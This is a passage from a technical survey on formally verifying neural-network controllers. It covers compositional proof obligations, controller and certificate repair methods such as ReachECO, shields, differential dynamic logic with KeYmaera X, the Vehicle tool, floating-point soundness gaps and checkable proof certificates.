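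It can discard more if the contradiction holds with a margin. In an example by Isac and colleagues, the left-hand side is at most −2. One derived bound had lowered the upper limit of a variable with coefficient 1 from 1 to 0. Without that bound, the left-hand side is at most −1, which is still negative, so the proof doesn't need it. The published algorithm would also drop a bound whose removal raises the maximum to exactly 0, but that eliminates the contradiction, so the comparison should be strict here.

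On six benchmark sets, the best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. On the set of neural certificates for control systems, the version that minimises each step separately cut the average proof from about 164,000 steps to 51,000, though that average covers only five proofs.

The researchers used this bookkeeping only to remove unnecessary bounds inside the verifier, but it could probably trace lemmas too. S, L2, L3 and L4 set the outer limits on the network's inputs, so if no remaining step in any cell uses the limit y ≤ 1, that half of L4 is unnecessary for L1.

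After a cell is cut, a verifier can also reuse some results from the earlier search. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how to record conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that cannot occur in any violation. The paper proves that a conflict remains valid for the same network if the new cell lies inside the old one and the new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old set. Both halves of the cell cut at x = 0.875 meet these conditions. The original search was for outputs above 0.7. The right half is searched for the same outputs, and the left half only for outputs above 0.95.

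Elsaleh and colleagues tested conflict reuse in Marabou on queries from the training of a certificate for spacecraft docking. On the 491 queries that needed cutting, reuse reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The verifier solved all of them within the 20-minute limit, two more than without reuse. Old conflicts may no longer hold if the contract becomes stricter, because more outputs are forbidden, or if sensor error widens the cell. Retraining the network also removes the guarantee that they hold, even if the cell and contract stay the same.

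## Repairing the lemma, the certificate or the controller

Which repairs can work depends on why the obligation failed. A loose bound needs a smaller cell, and a missing lemma needs to be added, but if the controller is unsafe, its outputs have to change. Any repair can invalidate finished parts of the proof, so it makes sense to start with the one that would invalidate the least.

### What to recheck

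An obligation's validity depends only on what its formula contains. For Schultz and colleagues, that is one lemma, its support set and one action, and for Zhou and Tripakis it includes one cell and its output bound. Neither paper gives a rule for repairs, but these definitions imply that only the obligations that mention the changed lemma or depend on the network's output on the changed cells need rechecking. The other formulas are unchanged, and the tools have already proved them.

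This gives a rough order of repairs, from the least disruptive to the most:

| Repair | Obligations to recheck |
|---|---|
| Cut a cell | The failed obligation, on each piece |
| Add a lemma | The new lemma's own obligations and the failed one |
| Change the controller on some cells | The network halves on those cells |
| Change an existing lemma | Its own obligations and those it supports |
| Retrain the controller | Every network half |

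Tightening a lemma can require less rechecking than loosening it. Suppose someone tightens L1 in the three-variable example from x + 0.1v ≤ 1 to x + 0.1v ≤ 0.98. The new L1 implies the old one, which the proof of S assumed, so that proof still holds and only L1's own obligations need rechecking. If someone loosens the limit to 1.02, L1 still holds at the start, but the proof of S fails.

If a retrained network still meets the old contracts, every environment half remains valid, because none of them contains the network. A change to the environment can affect both halves. For example, L1's contract includes x′, which the environment computes, so both halves of L1 would need rechecking if the controller acted every 0.15 seconds instead of every 0.1.

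### Repairing the example

In the example, the network sets the object's next speed a, and L1 still holds after a step if a ≤ 10(1 − x′). Suppose the network half of L1 fails only in the cell where x is between 0.94 and 0.96, v is between 0.2 and 0.4, and y takes any value in its range. An engineer can either add a lemma that excludes the cell or change the network's output inside it.

One lemma that excludes the cell is L5: if x ≥ 0.9, then v ≤ 0.1. No state in the cell satisfies L5, so once the network half of L1 assumes it, that obligation holds there. L5 has three obligations of its own:

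- L5 holds at the start, because x is at most 0.5.
- The environment half holds under the contract that a ≤ 0.1 whenever x′ ≥ 0.9, because v′ = a.
- The network half requires the network to meet this contract from every state that satisfies the lemmas, including L5.

Only the network half needs the network verifier. L1 still has its own contract, which is stricter near the edge. At x′ = 0.995, L5 allows an output of 0.1, but L1 allows only 0.05.

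Adding L5 works only if the object never enters the cell. Under the unsafe controller in the earlier simulation, the system reaches (0.95, 0.3, 0), so no true lemma can exclude that state. The network half of L5 would fail one step earlier, at (0.87, 0.8, 0), where x′ is 0.95 and the network outputs 0.3. If the bad outputs occur only at large values of y, the earlier lemma "x ≤ 0.5 or |y| ≤ 0.5" is a better choice than L5. The network does not affect y, so that lemma needs no contract.

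For the unsafe controller, the engineer has to change the output. Inside the failing cell, let the new output be the smaller of f(x, v, y) and 10(1 − x′). By the rule, only the network halves of L1 and L3 need rechecking, and only on this cell:

- L1's contract holds because the new output is never above 10(1 − x′).
- L3 holds because x′ is between 0.96 and 1 in this cell. The cap is therefore between 0 and 0.4, and the smaller of the cap and the old output stays between −2 and 2.

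The obligations of S, L2 and L4 still hold, as do all the environment halves and all the checks on the initial states. Ten of the twelve obligations are unchanged, and each of the other two requires one line of arithmetic.

In the simulation, the output at (0.95, 0.3, 0) is now 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the object moves to x = 0.98 with speed 0.2. This state lies outside the repaired cell, and the old run never visited it. The proof still covers it because L1's obligation in the neighbouring cell applies to every state there that satisfies the supporting lemmas. With reachability analysis, by contrast, a change to the controller alters all the later sets, so the tool has to compute them again.

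At the new state, x + 0.1v is exactly 1, so the repair leaves no margin, and a rounding error in the deployed controller could violate L1. Capping the output at 10(0.99 − x′) instead leaves a margin of 0.01.

### Finding the step to repair

The cap was easy to write down because L1 excludes exactly the losing set, the states from which no action can prevent a violation. For most systems, there is no known formula for that set. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that searches for the right place to intervene. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and output one fixed action in each. The paper's controllers are networks that can be trained by gradient descent and also expressed exactly as digital circuits.

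ReachECO repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the reachable states forwards, one control step at a time, as a collection of boxes. Each box lies in one policy cell, so its action is known exactly.
2. Test each box. It fails if the motion during the step may touch an unsafe state, or if the next states may include one already known to be losing.
3. Turn each failing box into an obligation to find a safe continuation of one step, by trying other actions.
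4. If there is none, go back to the box that led there and look for a safe continuation of two steps, then three, and so on.
5. When every failure has a continuation, choose one action for each policy cell so that all the continuations work together.
6. Resume the forward computation from the earliest step that the repair affects.

The search in steps 3 and 4 is like a game in which the program picks an action, the environment may then move to any of several boxes, and the program needs a safe action from each. The simulation from the example shows why the search must go back. At step 5 of the simulation, no one-step continuation exists because the speed is already set, but at step 4 a two-step continuation exists with any output up to 0.2.

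The search also shows that the state at step 5 is losing. ReachECO adds a box to its losing set when every available action leads entirely into states already in the set. Later searches can then stop earlier. If the losing set had included all states with x + 0.1v > 1 from the start, the test would have failed at step 4, and a one-step search would have found the repair.

Step 5 is necessary because repairing two failures may require different actions in the same policy cell. ReachECO keeps all the safe continuations it has found for each failure, and a constraint solver searches for a compatible combination, favoring actions close to the original ones. If there is none, the program goes back another step for some of the conflicting failures. It returns "unknown" only when the search has reached the initial states and still has no solution there.

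The finished repair is a small extra circuit that detects the repaired policy cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's integer output there. It adds zero everywhere else, so the behaviour outside those cells is unchanged.

### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about the procedure:

- **Soundness.** A returned controller is safe from all the initial states for the number of steps checked. It is safe for all time if the reachable set stops growing. This assumes that the computed sets never omit a possible state.
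- **Termination.** The procedure always ends, provided that the policy cells, the actions and the time horizon are finite and the constraint solver always finds a solution when there is one.
- **Relative completeness.** Suppose some controller with the same policy cells and actions would pass the verifier's own tests from every initial box. Then ReachECO finds a safe controller, provided that it tries every action and the conditions for termination hold.

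Repair terminates because there are finitely many controllers and every failure adds a constraint that the current controller violates. The program may drop some older constraints, but only when it adds one that starts at the initial states, and it never drops constraints of that kind. The theorem gives no useful time limit, though. One test system has 40,000 policy cells with nine options each, which makes 9⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ controllers.

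Completeness is relative to the verifier because overly large sets can make a safe controller fail the verifier's tests, so "unknown" doesn't prove that no repair exists. Kresse and colleagues call trying every action "largely aspirational", but a weaker version of the theorem requires only that the search tries the actions of some suitable controller.

Soundness depends on formulas, specific to each test system, that enclose the motion between control steps. Kresse and colleagues first derived these formulas with the help of generative AI and report that they then reviewed all AI-assisted work themselves.

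### Three repaired systems

The first test is a cruise control system with two state variables, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. The exact losing set is known here, since it consists of the states in which full braking comes too late. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. All five repaired controllers came with a proof for all time. The average time for repair and verification depended heavily on what the program knew about the losing set:

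| Knowledge of the losing set | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe states | 163 |
| Learned during the repair | 29 |
| Partly computed beforehand | 11 |
| Learned, with full braking as the only new action | 5 |
| Exact | 3 |

These times are for starting distances of up to 30 metres. At 100 metres, the searches had to go 11 or more steps deep, which was infeasible with 11 possible actions at each step. Repair at that distance needed either the exact losing set or the hint that braking was the right response. The model also allows relative accelerations of 100 m/s², about ten times gravity, so the repaired controllers are not ready for a real car.

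The second system, Docking2D, is a spacecraft that must keep below a speed limit as it approaches a docking point. It has four state variables, and the proof covers more than 850 steps, until the spacecraft docks. One of the three controllers needed no change, and another needed new actions in 5 policy cells. The third, which was safe in only 76% of simulated runs, needed them in 3,309 cells. That is less than 0.001% of its roughly 690 million cells, but the patch is nearly as large as the original circuit. A hand-written backup controller that steers towards the dock also helped the search here.

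Car2D, the third system, is a car that must reach a goal without hitting two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 of the 40,000 policy cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. The simulated runs almost never visited some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those cells caused rare crashes or only false alarms from oversized sets. The simulations can't rule out rare crashes, because 1,000 runs without a failure are still compatible with a crash rate of 0.3%.

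### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

A controller and its proof can both be correct until the environment changes. If an obstacle appears at x = 0.9 in the example, S becomes x ≤ 0.9, and L1 is too weak to prove it. For barrier certificates, Lv and colleagues address this problem with a method that keeps the old certificate B and the old controller wherever possible, and makes changes only inside the repair region, a box around the new obstacle.

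Inside the repair region, a new function B_new takes over. It must be at most 0 wherever the system can enter the region, positive on the obstacle, and satisfy B_new(x′) ≤ λ′·B_new(x) at each step from a state in the region outside the obstacle, where λ′ is a constant between 0 and 1. The complete certificate is

- V(x) = B(x) outside the region,
- V(x) = α·B_new(x) inside it,

with a positive constant α that adjusts the scale of the new function.

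The two functions also have to fit together when the system crosses the border. Lv and colleagues require that

- on entering, α·max B_new(after) ≤ λ·min B(before),
- on leaving, max B(after) ≤ α·λ′·min B_new(before),

where λ is the old certificate's constant, and "before" and "after" refer to the states on either side of the crossing step. Suppose λ and λ′ are both ½. If B is at least −3 before an entry and B_new is at most −0.5 after it, α must be at least 3. If B_new is at least −1 before an exit and B is at most −2 after it, α can be at most 4. Any α from 3 to 4 then works.

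These conditions are stricter than safety requires. The system stays safe as long as B_new is at most 0 after every entry and B is at most 0 after every exit, whatever the value of α. In the numerical example, both inequalities would hold with some margin.

### How the method finds the new function

Lv and colleagues represent B by a neural network and reuse all of it except the last layer. A simple change of coordinates maps the repair region onto the region where the old certificate was valid. For a fixed controller, the conditions on B_new are linear in the last-layer weights, so a standard linear program can find new ones.

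The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, but the program checks them only on a grid, so it requires them to hold there with a margin. If every state is within η of a grid point, and a condition's left-hand side changes by at most K per unit of distance, then a value of at most −Kη at the grid points ensures a value of at most 0 everywhere.

The margin is larger for the condition on steps, because a small change in the state also changes the controller's action and the next state. If the action changes at most four times as fast as the state, the next state changes at most as fast as the state and action together, and λ′ is 1, then the condition on steps requires six times the margin of the others. A finer grid reduces the margins, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

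The program tries three stages in turn:

1. Keep the controller and solve for the last layer of B_new.
2. If that fails, adjust the controller inside the region as well. The linear program measures by how much the conditions fail, and gradient descent changes the controller to reduce that amount.
3. If that also fails, retrain both the controller and the certificate from scratch, but only inside the region.

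A final check then verifies the conditions at the border.

### How much depends on the reachability analysis

The border conditions cover only crossings that the updated system can make. Lv and colleagues use a reachability tool to find these crossings, so the guarantee depends on the tool finding all of them. Suppose the tool misses an entry state where B_new is 0.4. With λ′ = ½, the value after the next step may be as high as 0.2. Since B_new can take any positive value on the obstacle, the proof does not rule out a collision.

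The proof may also cover only a limited time. The theorem guarantees safety for all time, so the proof must account for every crossing that can ever happen. Lv and colleagues name the reachability tool they used but don't report a time horizon or say whether the computed sets stopped growing. Unless the sets stopped growing, the proof covers only crossings within the horizon.

The old certificate offers a way to avoid the reachability analysis. As long as the proof works, every state that the system visits outside the region satisfies B ≤ 0. It is therefore enough to check two one-step conditions:

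- If a step starts outside the region with B ≤ 0 and ends inside, B_new is at most 0 afterwards.
- If a step starts inside the region with B_new ≤ 0 and ends outside, B is at most 0 afterwards.

These are ordinary proof obligations, and a proof graph can include them as cells. But they are harder to satisfy, because in some unreachable states with B ≤ 0 the system may be approaching the obstacle too fast to stop. The reachability analysis has the advantage of excluding such states.

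The method also assumes that obstacles appear only where the repair region contains no initial state and does not overlap an old unsafe region. With several new obstacles, the system must not be able to jump from one repair region to another in a single step. If it can, Lv and colleagues suggest treating the obstacles as a single larger obstacle. They also assume that each obstacle's position is known exactly, unless the obstacle is enlarged to allow for errors.

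### Twenty new obstacles

Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small control problems, including a pendulum and a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. In each, five obstacles appeared one after another. The method succeeded in all 20 cases. Fifteen needed only the first stage, three needed the second and two needed the third. The median time was 29 seconds, but the first obstacle in the pendulum problem took more than 15 minutes.

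Retraining the whole controller and certificate succeeded within two hours in only three of the 20 cases. Local repair was 3.5, 22 and 26 times as fast in those three cases, and the reported 17.3-fold speed-up is their average. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% below that of the original controller, which had not been proven to avoid them.

Much of the speed-up comes from working on a small region. Lv and colleagues also timed local retraining from scratch for every obstacle, and it always took less than 12 minutes. In one case where global retraining took 1,516 seconds, local retraining took 222, and reusing the old certificate reduced this to 66, not counting the final check.

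The size of the region also affects repair. At 60% of the default size, repair failed on all four problems. At 140%, two problems needed the second stage and the other two needed the third. Someone using the method on a new system should expect to try several sizes.

### When to retrain instead

Retraining is the natural choice when a controller is bad almost everywhere, since a patch would have to cover most of the state space. It also works for controllers too complicated to patch, and it can create a margin where there was none. But it changes the network everywhere, may introduce new failures, and isn't guaranteed to produce a safe controller.

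Kresse and colleagues compared it with ReachECO on the cruise control system, with starting distances up to 100 metres. The last method in the table knew only the unsafe states, and the others had the exact losing set:

| Method | Type of controller | Proved safe | Seconds | Outputs changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Circuit | Yes | 2 | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Retraining on failures | Circuit | Yes | 25 | 96.9% | 0.324 |
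| Retraining on failures | ReLU network | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| Patch network (REASSURE) | ReLU network | Not checked | 88 | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| Retraining with a safety reward (STLGym) | ReLU network | No | 47 | 41.4% | 0.151 |

Retraining produced a proof in two of the three versions. For the ReLU network, retraining's average change was no larger than ReachECO's, but it affected far more outputs. The comparison between types of controller is only rough, because the ReLU network was already safer. The patch network changed the least, but the verifier did not support the patched network, so its safety is unknown. The cap in the three-variable example could have the same problem if the patch contained operations that the verifier couldn't handle.

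After a controller is retrained, a verifier can reuse work from the old proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the case splits in the old network's proof instead of a single unsplit problem. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) similarly reuses the old proof of each case where it still holds, but notes that many of these proofs fail if the network has changed a lot. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) includes a method that prepares for small changes by replacing each weight with an interval and proving the property for every network within those intervals. If the retrained weights stay inside them, the old result still applies, so a proof graph would need no rechecking.

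### When to use a shield

A shield is a program that monitors the controller while it runs and replaces any unsafe action. It needs no change to the controller, and it can deal with obstacles that appear only briefly. However, it has to check continuously, and the device must be able to do this in time.

Lv and colleagues compared their repairs with a shield over 200 runs in each setting. With one new obstacle, the shield took 102 to 1,403 seconds of computing time in total, and the one-time repair took 50 to 932 seconds. If the shield's time is spread evenly over the runs, repair takes less computing time overall after about 50 to 130 runs, depending on the problem. For an obstacle that will be gone after ten runs, the shield takes less. Lv and colleagues claim an advantage for repair only when the change is lasting.

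With three obstacles, all the repaired systems succeeded in every run. The shielded systems succeeded in 97% and 99% of runs on two of the problems and in every run on the others. Lv and colleagues don't define success, so the failures may have been missed goals rather than collisions.

While the program spends 15 minutes on a new certificate, the system has no valid proof for the changed environment. During that time, the system has to stop, or a shield or some other mechanism has to keep it safe.

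Shields also fit well into a compositional proof. In the three-variable example, if the cap 10(1 − x′) applied everywhere instead of only in the failing cell, L1's contract would hold for any network, and engineers could retrain the controller without rechecking L1. Kresse and colleagues describe their repaired controller as close to a sparse shield built into the circuit in advance, which avoids checks at run time. Both approaches require knowing which actions are safe in the long run. In the example, a single formula gives those actions. ReachECO has to search for them, and so far Kresse and colleagues have tried it only on systems with two to four state variables. The evidence for local certificate repair is just as limited. Both studies are recent preprints, and neither tests a system as large as the 12-variable quadrotor in the verification contest.

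## Joining results from different tools into one checked proof

In the repaired three-variable example, an SMT solver proves ten of the twelve obligations and a network verifier proves the other two. Together, the twelve imply that the object never passes x = 1, but neither tool checks this implication. Someone still has to show that these are the right twelve formulas, that x, v and a mean the same in both tools, and that the device runs the same network that the verifier examined.

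### From a safe envelope to a condition on the network

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for programs that mix ordinary steps with differential equations. It can state the safety of a whole loop in one formula:

φ ⇒ [(ctrl; plant)\*] ψ

Here φ describes the initial states, ctrl is the controller, plant is the motion until the controller acts again, and ψ is the safety condition. The star means that ctrl and plant repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean that ψ holds after every possible run. KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for such formulas.

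A trained network is too large for anyone to reason about it by hand in this logic. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, get round this with VerSAILLE. Their method starts from a control envelope, a controller that allows a range of actions in each state instead of choosing one. It has four steps:

1. Prove in dL that the loop is safe with the envelope as its controller. This proof also supplies an inductive invariant.
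2. Derive from the envelope a formula, the controller monitor, that holds only for actions the envelope allows. A technique named ModelPlex does this.
3. Ask a network verifier for a state in the invariant where the network's action violates the monitor.
4. If there is none, the envelope allows everything the network does, so the envelope's safety proof also covers the network.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a toy car at position p. The controller sets the velocity v directly, at most T seconds pass before it acts again, and safety means p > 0. The envelope allows any v with p + Tv > 0. As in the three-variable example, the constant speed during a step keeps the car safe between control steps too. The verifier then has to prove

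p > 0 ⇒ p + T·f(p) > 0,

which contains no differential equation. The monitor plays the part of a bridge predicate, but it comes from an existing safety proof.

Step 4 relies on the theorem that if a dL formula is valid for the envelope and a sound verifier finds no violation, the same formula is valid with the network in place of the envelope. The network has to be a dL program to appear in the formula, so Teuber and colleagues define its "mirror", a dL program that computes exactly what the network computes. The method doesn't require running the prover on the mirror.

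### What VerSAILLE found

The monitors of realistic systems contain products and squares. For example, a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. The network verifiers available to Teuber and colleagues accepted only linear conditions, so they built a second method, Mosaic. It divides the inputs into regions, encloses each nonlinear condition between linear ones, and passes the resulting queries to an existing verifier.

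The linear conditions can cause false alarms, so Mosaic uses an SMT solver to check whether a violation is real. A ReLU network is linear on some region around any counterexample, and Mosaic puts that linear formula into the original nonlinear condition. The solver then handles only the network's few inputs rather than every neuron.

The main case study was a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advice determines which network applies. For an intruder in level flight, Teuber and colleagues proved two of the eight cases safe: previous advice of "do not climb" and of "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes, and one would have failed without the exact check on false alarms.

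The other six cases were unsafe. In one example, the network changes its advice from climb to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. Listing all the unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case. A flight can pass from a safe network to an unsafe one as the advice changes, so the two proofs don't show that the whole system is safe. They also leave out the advice "clear of conflict". A partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples even in the two cases with proofs.

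The method also handled a cruise control system in 47 to 300 seconds. For an airship in gusty wind, it showed that a controller was unsafe in large parts of its input space. The controller's average performance was still very good because the failures required unlikely gusts.

### Two networks on a highway

Prebet and colleagues then applied VerSAILLE to a published case study in which one car follows another in a single lane. The follower acts at least every T seconds and can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The car ahead may brake at full force at any moment, while the follower is guaranteed only its minimum braking force. KeYmaera X proved an envelope safe for all values of these limits.

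The invariant requires, roughly, that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching. In every such state, the network

- may always brake,
- may hold its speed only if it could do so for T seconds, then brake, and still stop in time,
- may accelerate only if it could do so for T seconds, then brake, and still stop in time.

Write x₁ and v₁ for the follower's position and speed, x₂ and v₂ for those of the car ahead, and L for a car's length. If b is the follower's weakest braking and B the strongest braking of the car ahead, the second rule is

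x₁ + v₁T + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B).

For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second with equal brakes and T = 1, the braking distances cancel, so their positions must be more than 30 metres plus a car's length apart.

The network outputs three numbers, one for each action, and other software sets the acceleration by carrying out the action with the largest number. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote down their assumptions about that software and used KeYmaera X to prove that, under these assumptions, the simplified condition is equivalent to the full one.

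They couldn't use the controllers supplied with the case study, because "brake" meant something else there. It lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. They trained two networks of their own:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of verification | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Unsafe regions found | about 14,900 | 11,059 |
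| Crashes in ordinary simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes when the car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The crashes come from simulations started in states the verifier had already marked as unsafe. They show that the violations are real but don't measure how often each car would crash on the road, and the two columns don't provide a ranking of the networks.

The first network was trained in a simulator where the car ahead rarely brakes hard. When tested with a car ahead that braked hard, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all from safe starting states. Adding either a run-time monitor or a shield built from the same dL proof reduced the number of crashes to zero.

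Prebet and colleagues added emergency braking to the second network's training. The network completed 1,000 such runs without a crash, so a tester would probably have passed it, but the verifier found its 11,059 unsafe regions.

In 221 of the second network's simulations, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the dL proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes. With finer steps, the car no longer crashed under full braking, but in almost all of these cases it still crashed when it followed the network's action.

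### Vehicle: one specification for both tools

VerSAILLE joins the network verifier's result to the dL proof with a theorem proved on paper, so no program checks that the condition given to the verifier is the one the dL proof needs. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* aims to close this gap with Vehicle. Vehicle's developers know of no earlier attempt at this kind of proof besides VerSAILLE.

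Users of the tool Vehicle write one file that lists the network's inputs and outputs and the property the network must have. From this file, Vehicle generates a training objective, queries for the verifier Marabou, and definitions for a theorem prover. The prover receives the network as a function whose contents are hidden and which has one known property. The rest of the safety proof must therefore work for any function with that property.

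Vehicle supports four provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Its developers proved one example in all four, a car that a network keeps on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network reads the current and previous sensor values, sₖ and sₖ₋₁, and outputs a change in velocity, cₖ. Its contract is that if both readings are within 3.25 of the centre, then

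|cₖ + 2sₖ − sₖ₋₁| < 1.25.

A little arithmetic shows why this is enough. The position changes by the velocity plus the wind at each step, which gives

pₖ₊₁ = 2pₖ − pₖ₋₁ + cₖ + (change in wind).

Each reading is the position plus an error eₖ. Let δ be the quantity between the bars in the contract. Substituting for cₖ cancels the positions and leaves

pₖ₊₁ = δ − 2eₖ + eₖ₋₁ + (change in wind).

The absolute value of the right-hand side is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3. The next reading is therefore within 3.25, so the contract applies again at the next step, and the car always stays within 3 of the centre.

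The larger example is the device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network takes the drug's concentration in the blood and four facts about the patient as input. Its contract is that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak contribution stays below a safe limit. The device also has to wait until earlier doses have peaked, so their contribution can only fall after that. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long.

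The time of the peak depends on logarithms, which Marabou can't handle. So the query uses rounded numbers, and Rocq proves that they enclose the true values. The Rocq proof covers a range of absorption and elimination rates, but each Marabou run covers only the rates the user enters, such as 3.5 and 4.5 in the published command.

The prover checks the argument about the car or the patient, but it assumes that Marabou's answer is correct and that Vehicle translates the property correctly. Vehicle's developers prove that the translation preserves meaning, but their proof assumes that the type-checker and two other parts of the compiler are correct. In Agda, Vehicle represents real numbers as fractions, which is unsound for networks that use functions such as tanh.

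### Different numbers in different tools

A joined proof can fail even when every tool answers correctly, because the tools may use different values for the same quantity. Suppose the network in the three-variable example outputs half the intended speed, and other software doubles it. If the query leaves out the doubling, the verifier accepts an output of 0.2 at x′ = 0.98. The object then moves at 0.4, so x′ + 0.1v′ is 1.02 and L1 fails, although both tools reported success.

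Running a few states through the deployed software and comparing the resulting actions with those in the proof reveals this fault. It is a real risk because scaling is routine for networks. For instance, the highway network takes as input distances divided by five times the speed limit, and Prebet and colleagues included this scaling in their condition. Another safeguard is to put the scaling in the network file, so that the verifier covers it too.

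Rounding is harder to rule out. The proof uses real numbers, while a device uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the format has no room for the 1, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a deployed network's output can fall outside a verifier's bounds even when those bounds are correct for the real-valued output. More exact arithmetic inside the verifier doesn't help, because the device still rounds. All the verifiers they tested failed on networks designed to exploit the difference. A "proved" result from a verifier therefore guarantees nothing about the network on the device, although these failures don't show that ordinary networks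 deviate much. Earlier, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound.

Tests may never reveal rounding errors, because these errors matter only where the proof has almost no margin. The best protection is a margin larger than the error. In the repaired example, the stricter cap, 10(0.99 − x′), absorbs an output error of up to 0.1 if the position is exact. Someone still has to bound the device's error. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors can be bounded. For run-time monitors, the tool VeriPhy generates code with proved machine arithmetic, but the highway experiments used a simpler Python version without that guarantee.

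### Wrong verdicts and proof certificates

One could instead verify the code that implements the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven general software verifiers on 912 such problems. The paper reports that 3% of the verdicts were wrong, but most verdicts were inconclusive. Of the 970 definite verdicts, 213 (22%) were wrong. Nearly all of these were false alarms, which waste time but can't make an unsafe system look safe. The exceptions came from PeSCo, which reported 34 programs as safe when 10 of them were unsafe.

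A false alarm is easy to expose if the verifier supplies an input, since anyone can run the network on it. The organisers of the yearly contest for network verifiers do this. They ignored the outputs that tools reported with their counterexamples, because some were missing or differed from what the network computes (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

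A false "proved" can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The contest therefore included SoundnessBench, a set of problems that all have a hidden counterexample, so any "proved" there probably reveals a bug. The scoring also discourages guessing by giving 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one. A guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right.

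Neither measure shows whether a particular answer is correct. A proof certificate can, because it records the verifier's reasoning so that a separate program, the proof checker, can check it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that checking certificates is more practical than proving the verifier correct, which would be nearly infeasible for such a large program. The checker must be much simpler than the verifier and give strong guarantees.

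A small certificate shows the principle. Take the controller a = 10(0.9 − x′) and the contract of L5, that a ≤ 0.1 whenever x′ ≥ 0.9. Where the clamp is inactive, any violation would satisfy three inequalities:

- a + 10x′ ≤ 9, from the controller,
- −x′ ≤ −0.9, from the region,
- −a ≤ −0.1, from the violation.

Multiplying the three inequalities by 1, 10 and 1 and adding them cancels everything on the left and gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. The certificate consists of the three multipliers. They can take a long search to find, but the checker only has to multiply and add. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) does this check with exact fractions and shows that the time it takes grows only in proportion to the size of the inequalities and multipliers. For a whole network, the checker also has to confirm that the certificates cover every combination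 of active and inactive ReLUs.

Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so it is also exposed to rounding errors. Imandra has a checker that has been proved correct and can import Marabou's certificates. Vehicle's developers hope to use it, which would mean that Marabou no longer has to be trusted.

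In *PICID* (2025), producing certificates in a standard format made Marabou 1.18 to 1.6 times slower on queries where the property holds. Checking them exposed flaws, either because no correct proof could be built or because the proof contained marked gaps. Certificates can also be extremely large, so Isac and colleagues worked on shrinking them.

A certificate proves only the query that the verifier received. It can't reveal wrong scaling, a missing cell or rounding on the device.

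### Missing cells and changed files

A missing cell doesn't make the proof fail, because no obligation exists for that cell. For example, suppose the verifier times out on the cell where x is between 0.75 and 1 and v is between 0 and 1. If the script that collects the results checks only for counterexamples, it finds none and reports success.

The guard is one more formula for the SMT solver. It describes a state that satisfies the lemmas and lies in none of the cells with a "proved" result:

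S ∧ L1 ∧ L2 ∧ L3 ∧ L4 ∧ ¬p₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬pₙ

If the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, the cells cover everything. Here it would instead return an uncovered state, such as x = 0.9, v = 0.5. Adding up the cells' volumes can't replace this check, because an overlap in one place can hide a gap in another. Mistakes are likely at boundaries because tools treat "less than" and "at most" differently, so neighbouring cells should both include their common boundary. Vehicle's developers, for example, had to adapt their drug specification because of Marabou's limits with strict inequalities.

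A proof can also become outdated when someone retrains or replaces the network. The old results stay the same, so the problem goes unnoticed unless someone compares the network files. To catch such changes, Vehicle stores a hash of the network file with the result. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. When Agda or Rocq rechecks the safety proof, Vehicle can compare the hashes. The links to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra don't have this feature yet, so users would have to check for changes themselves.

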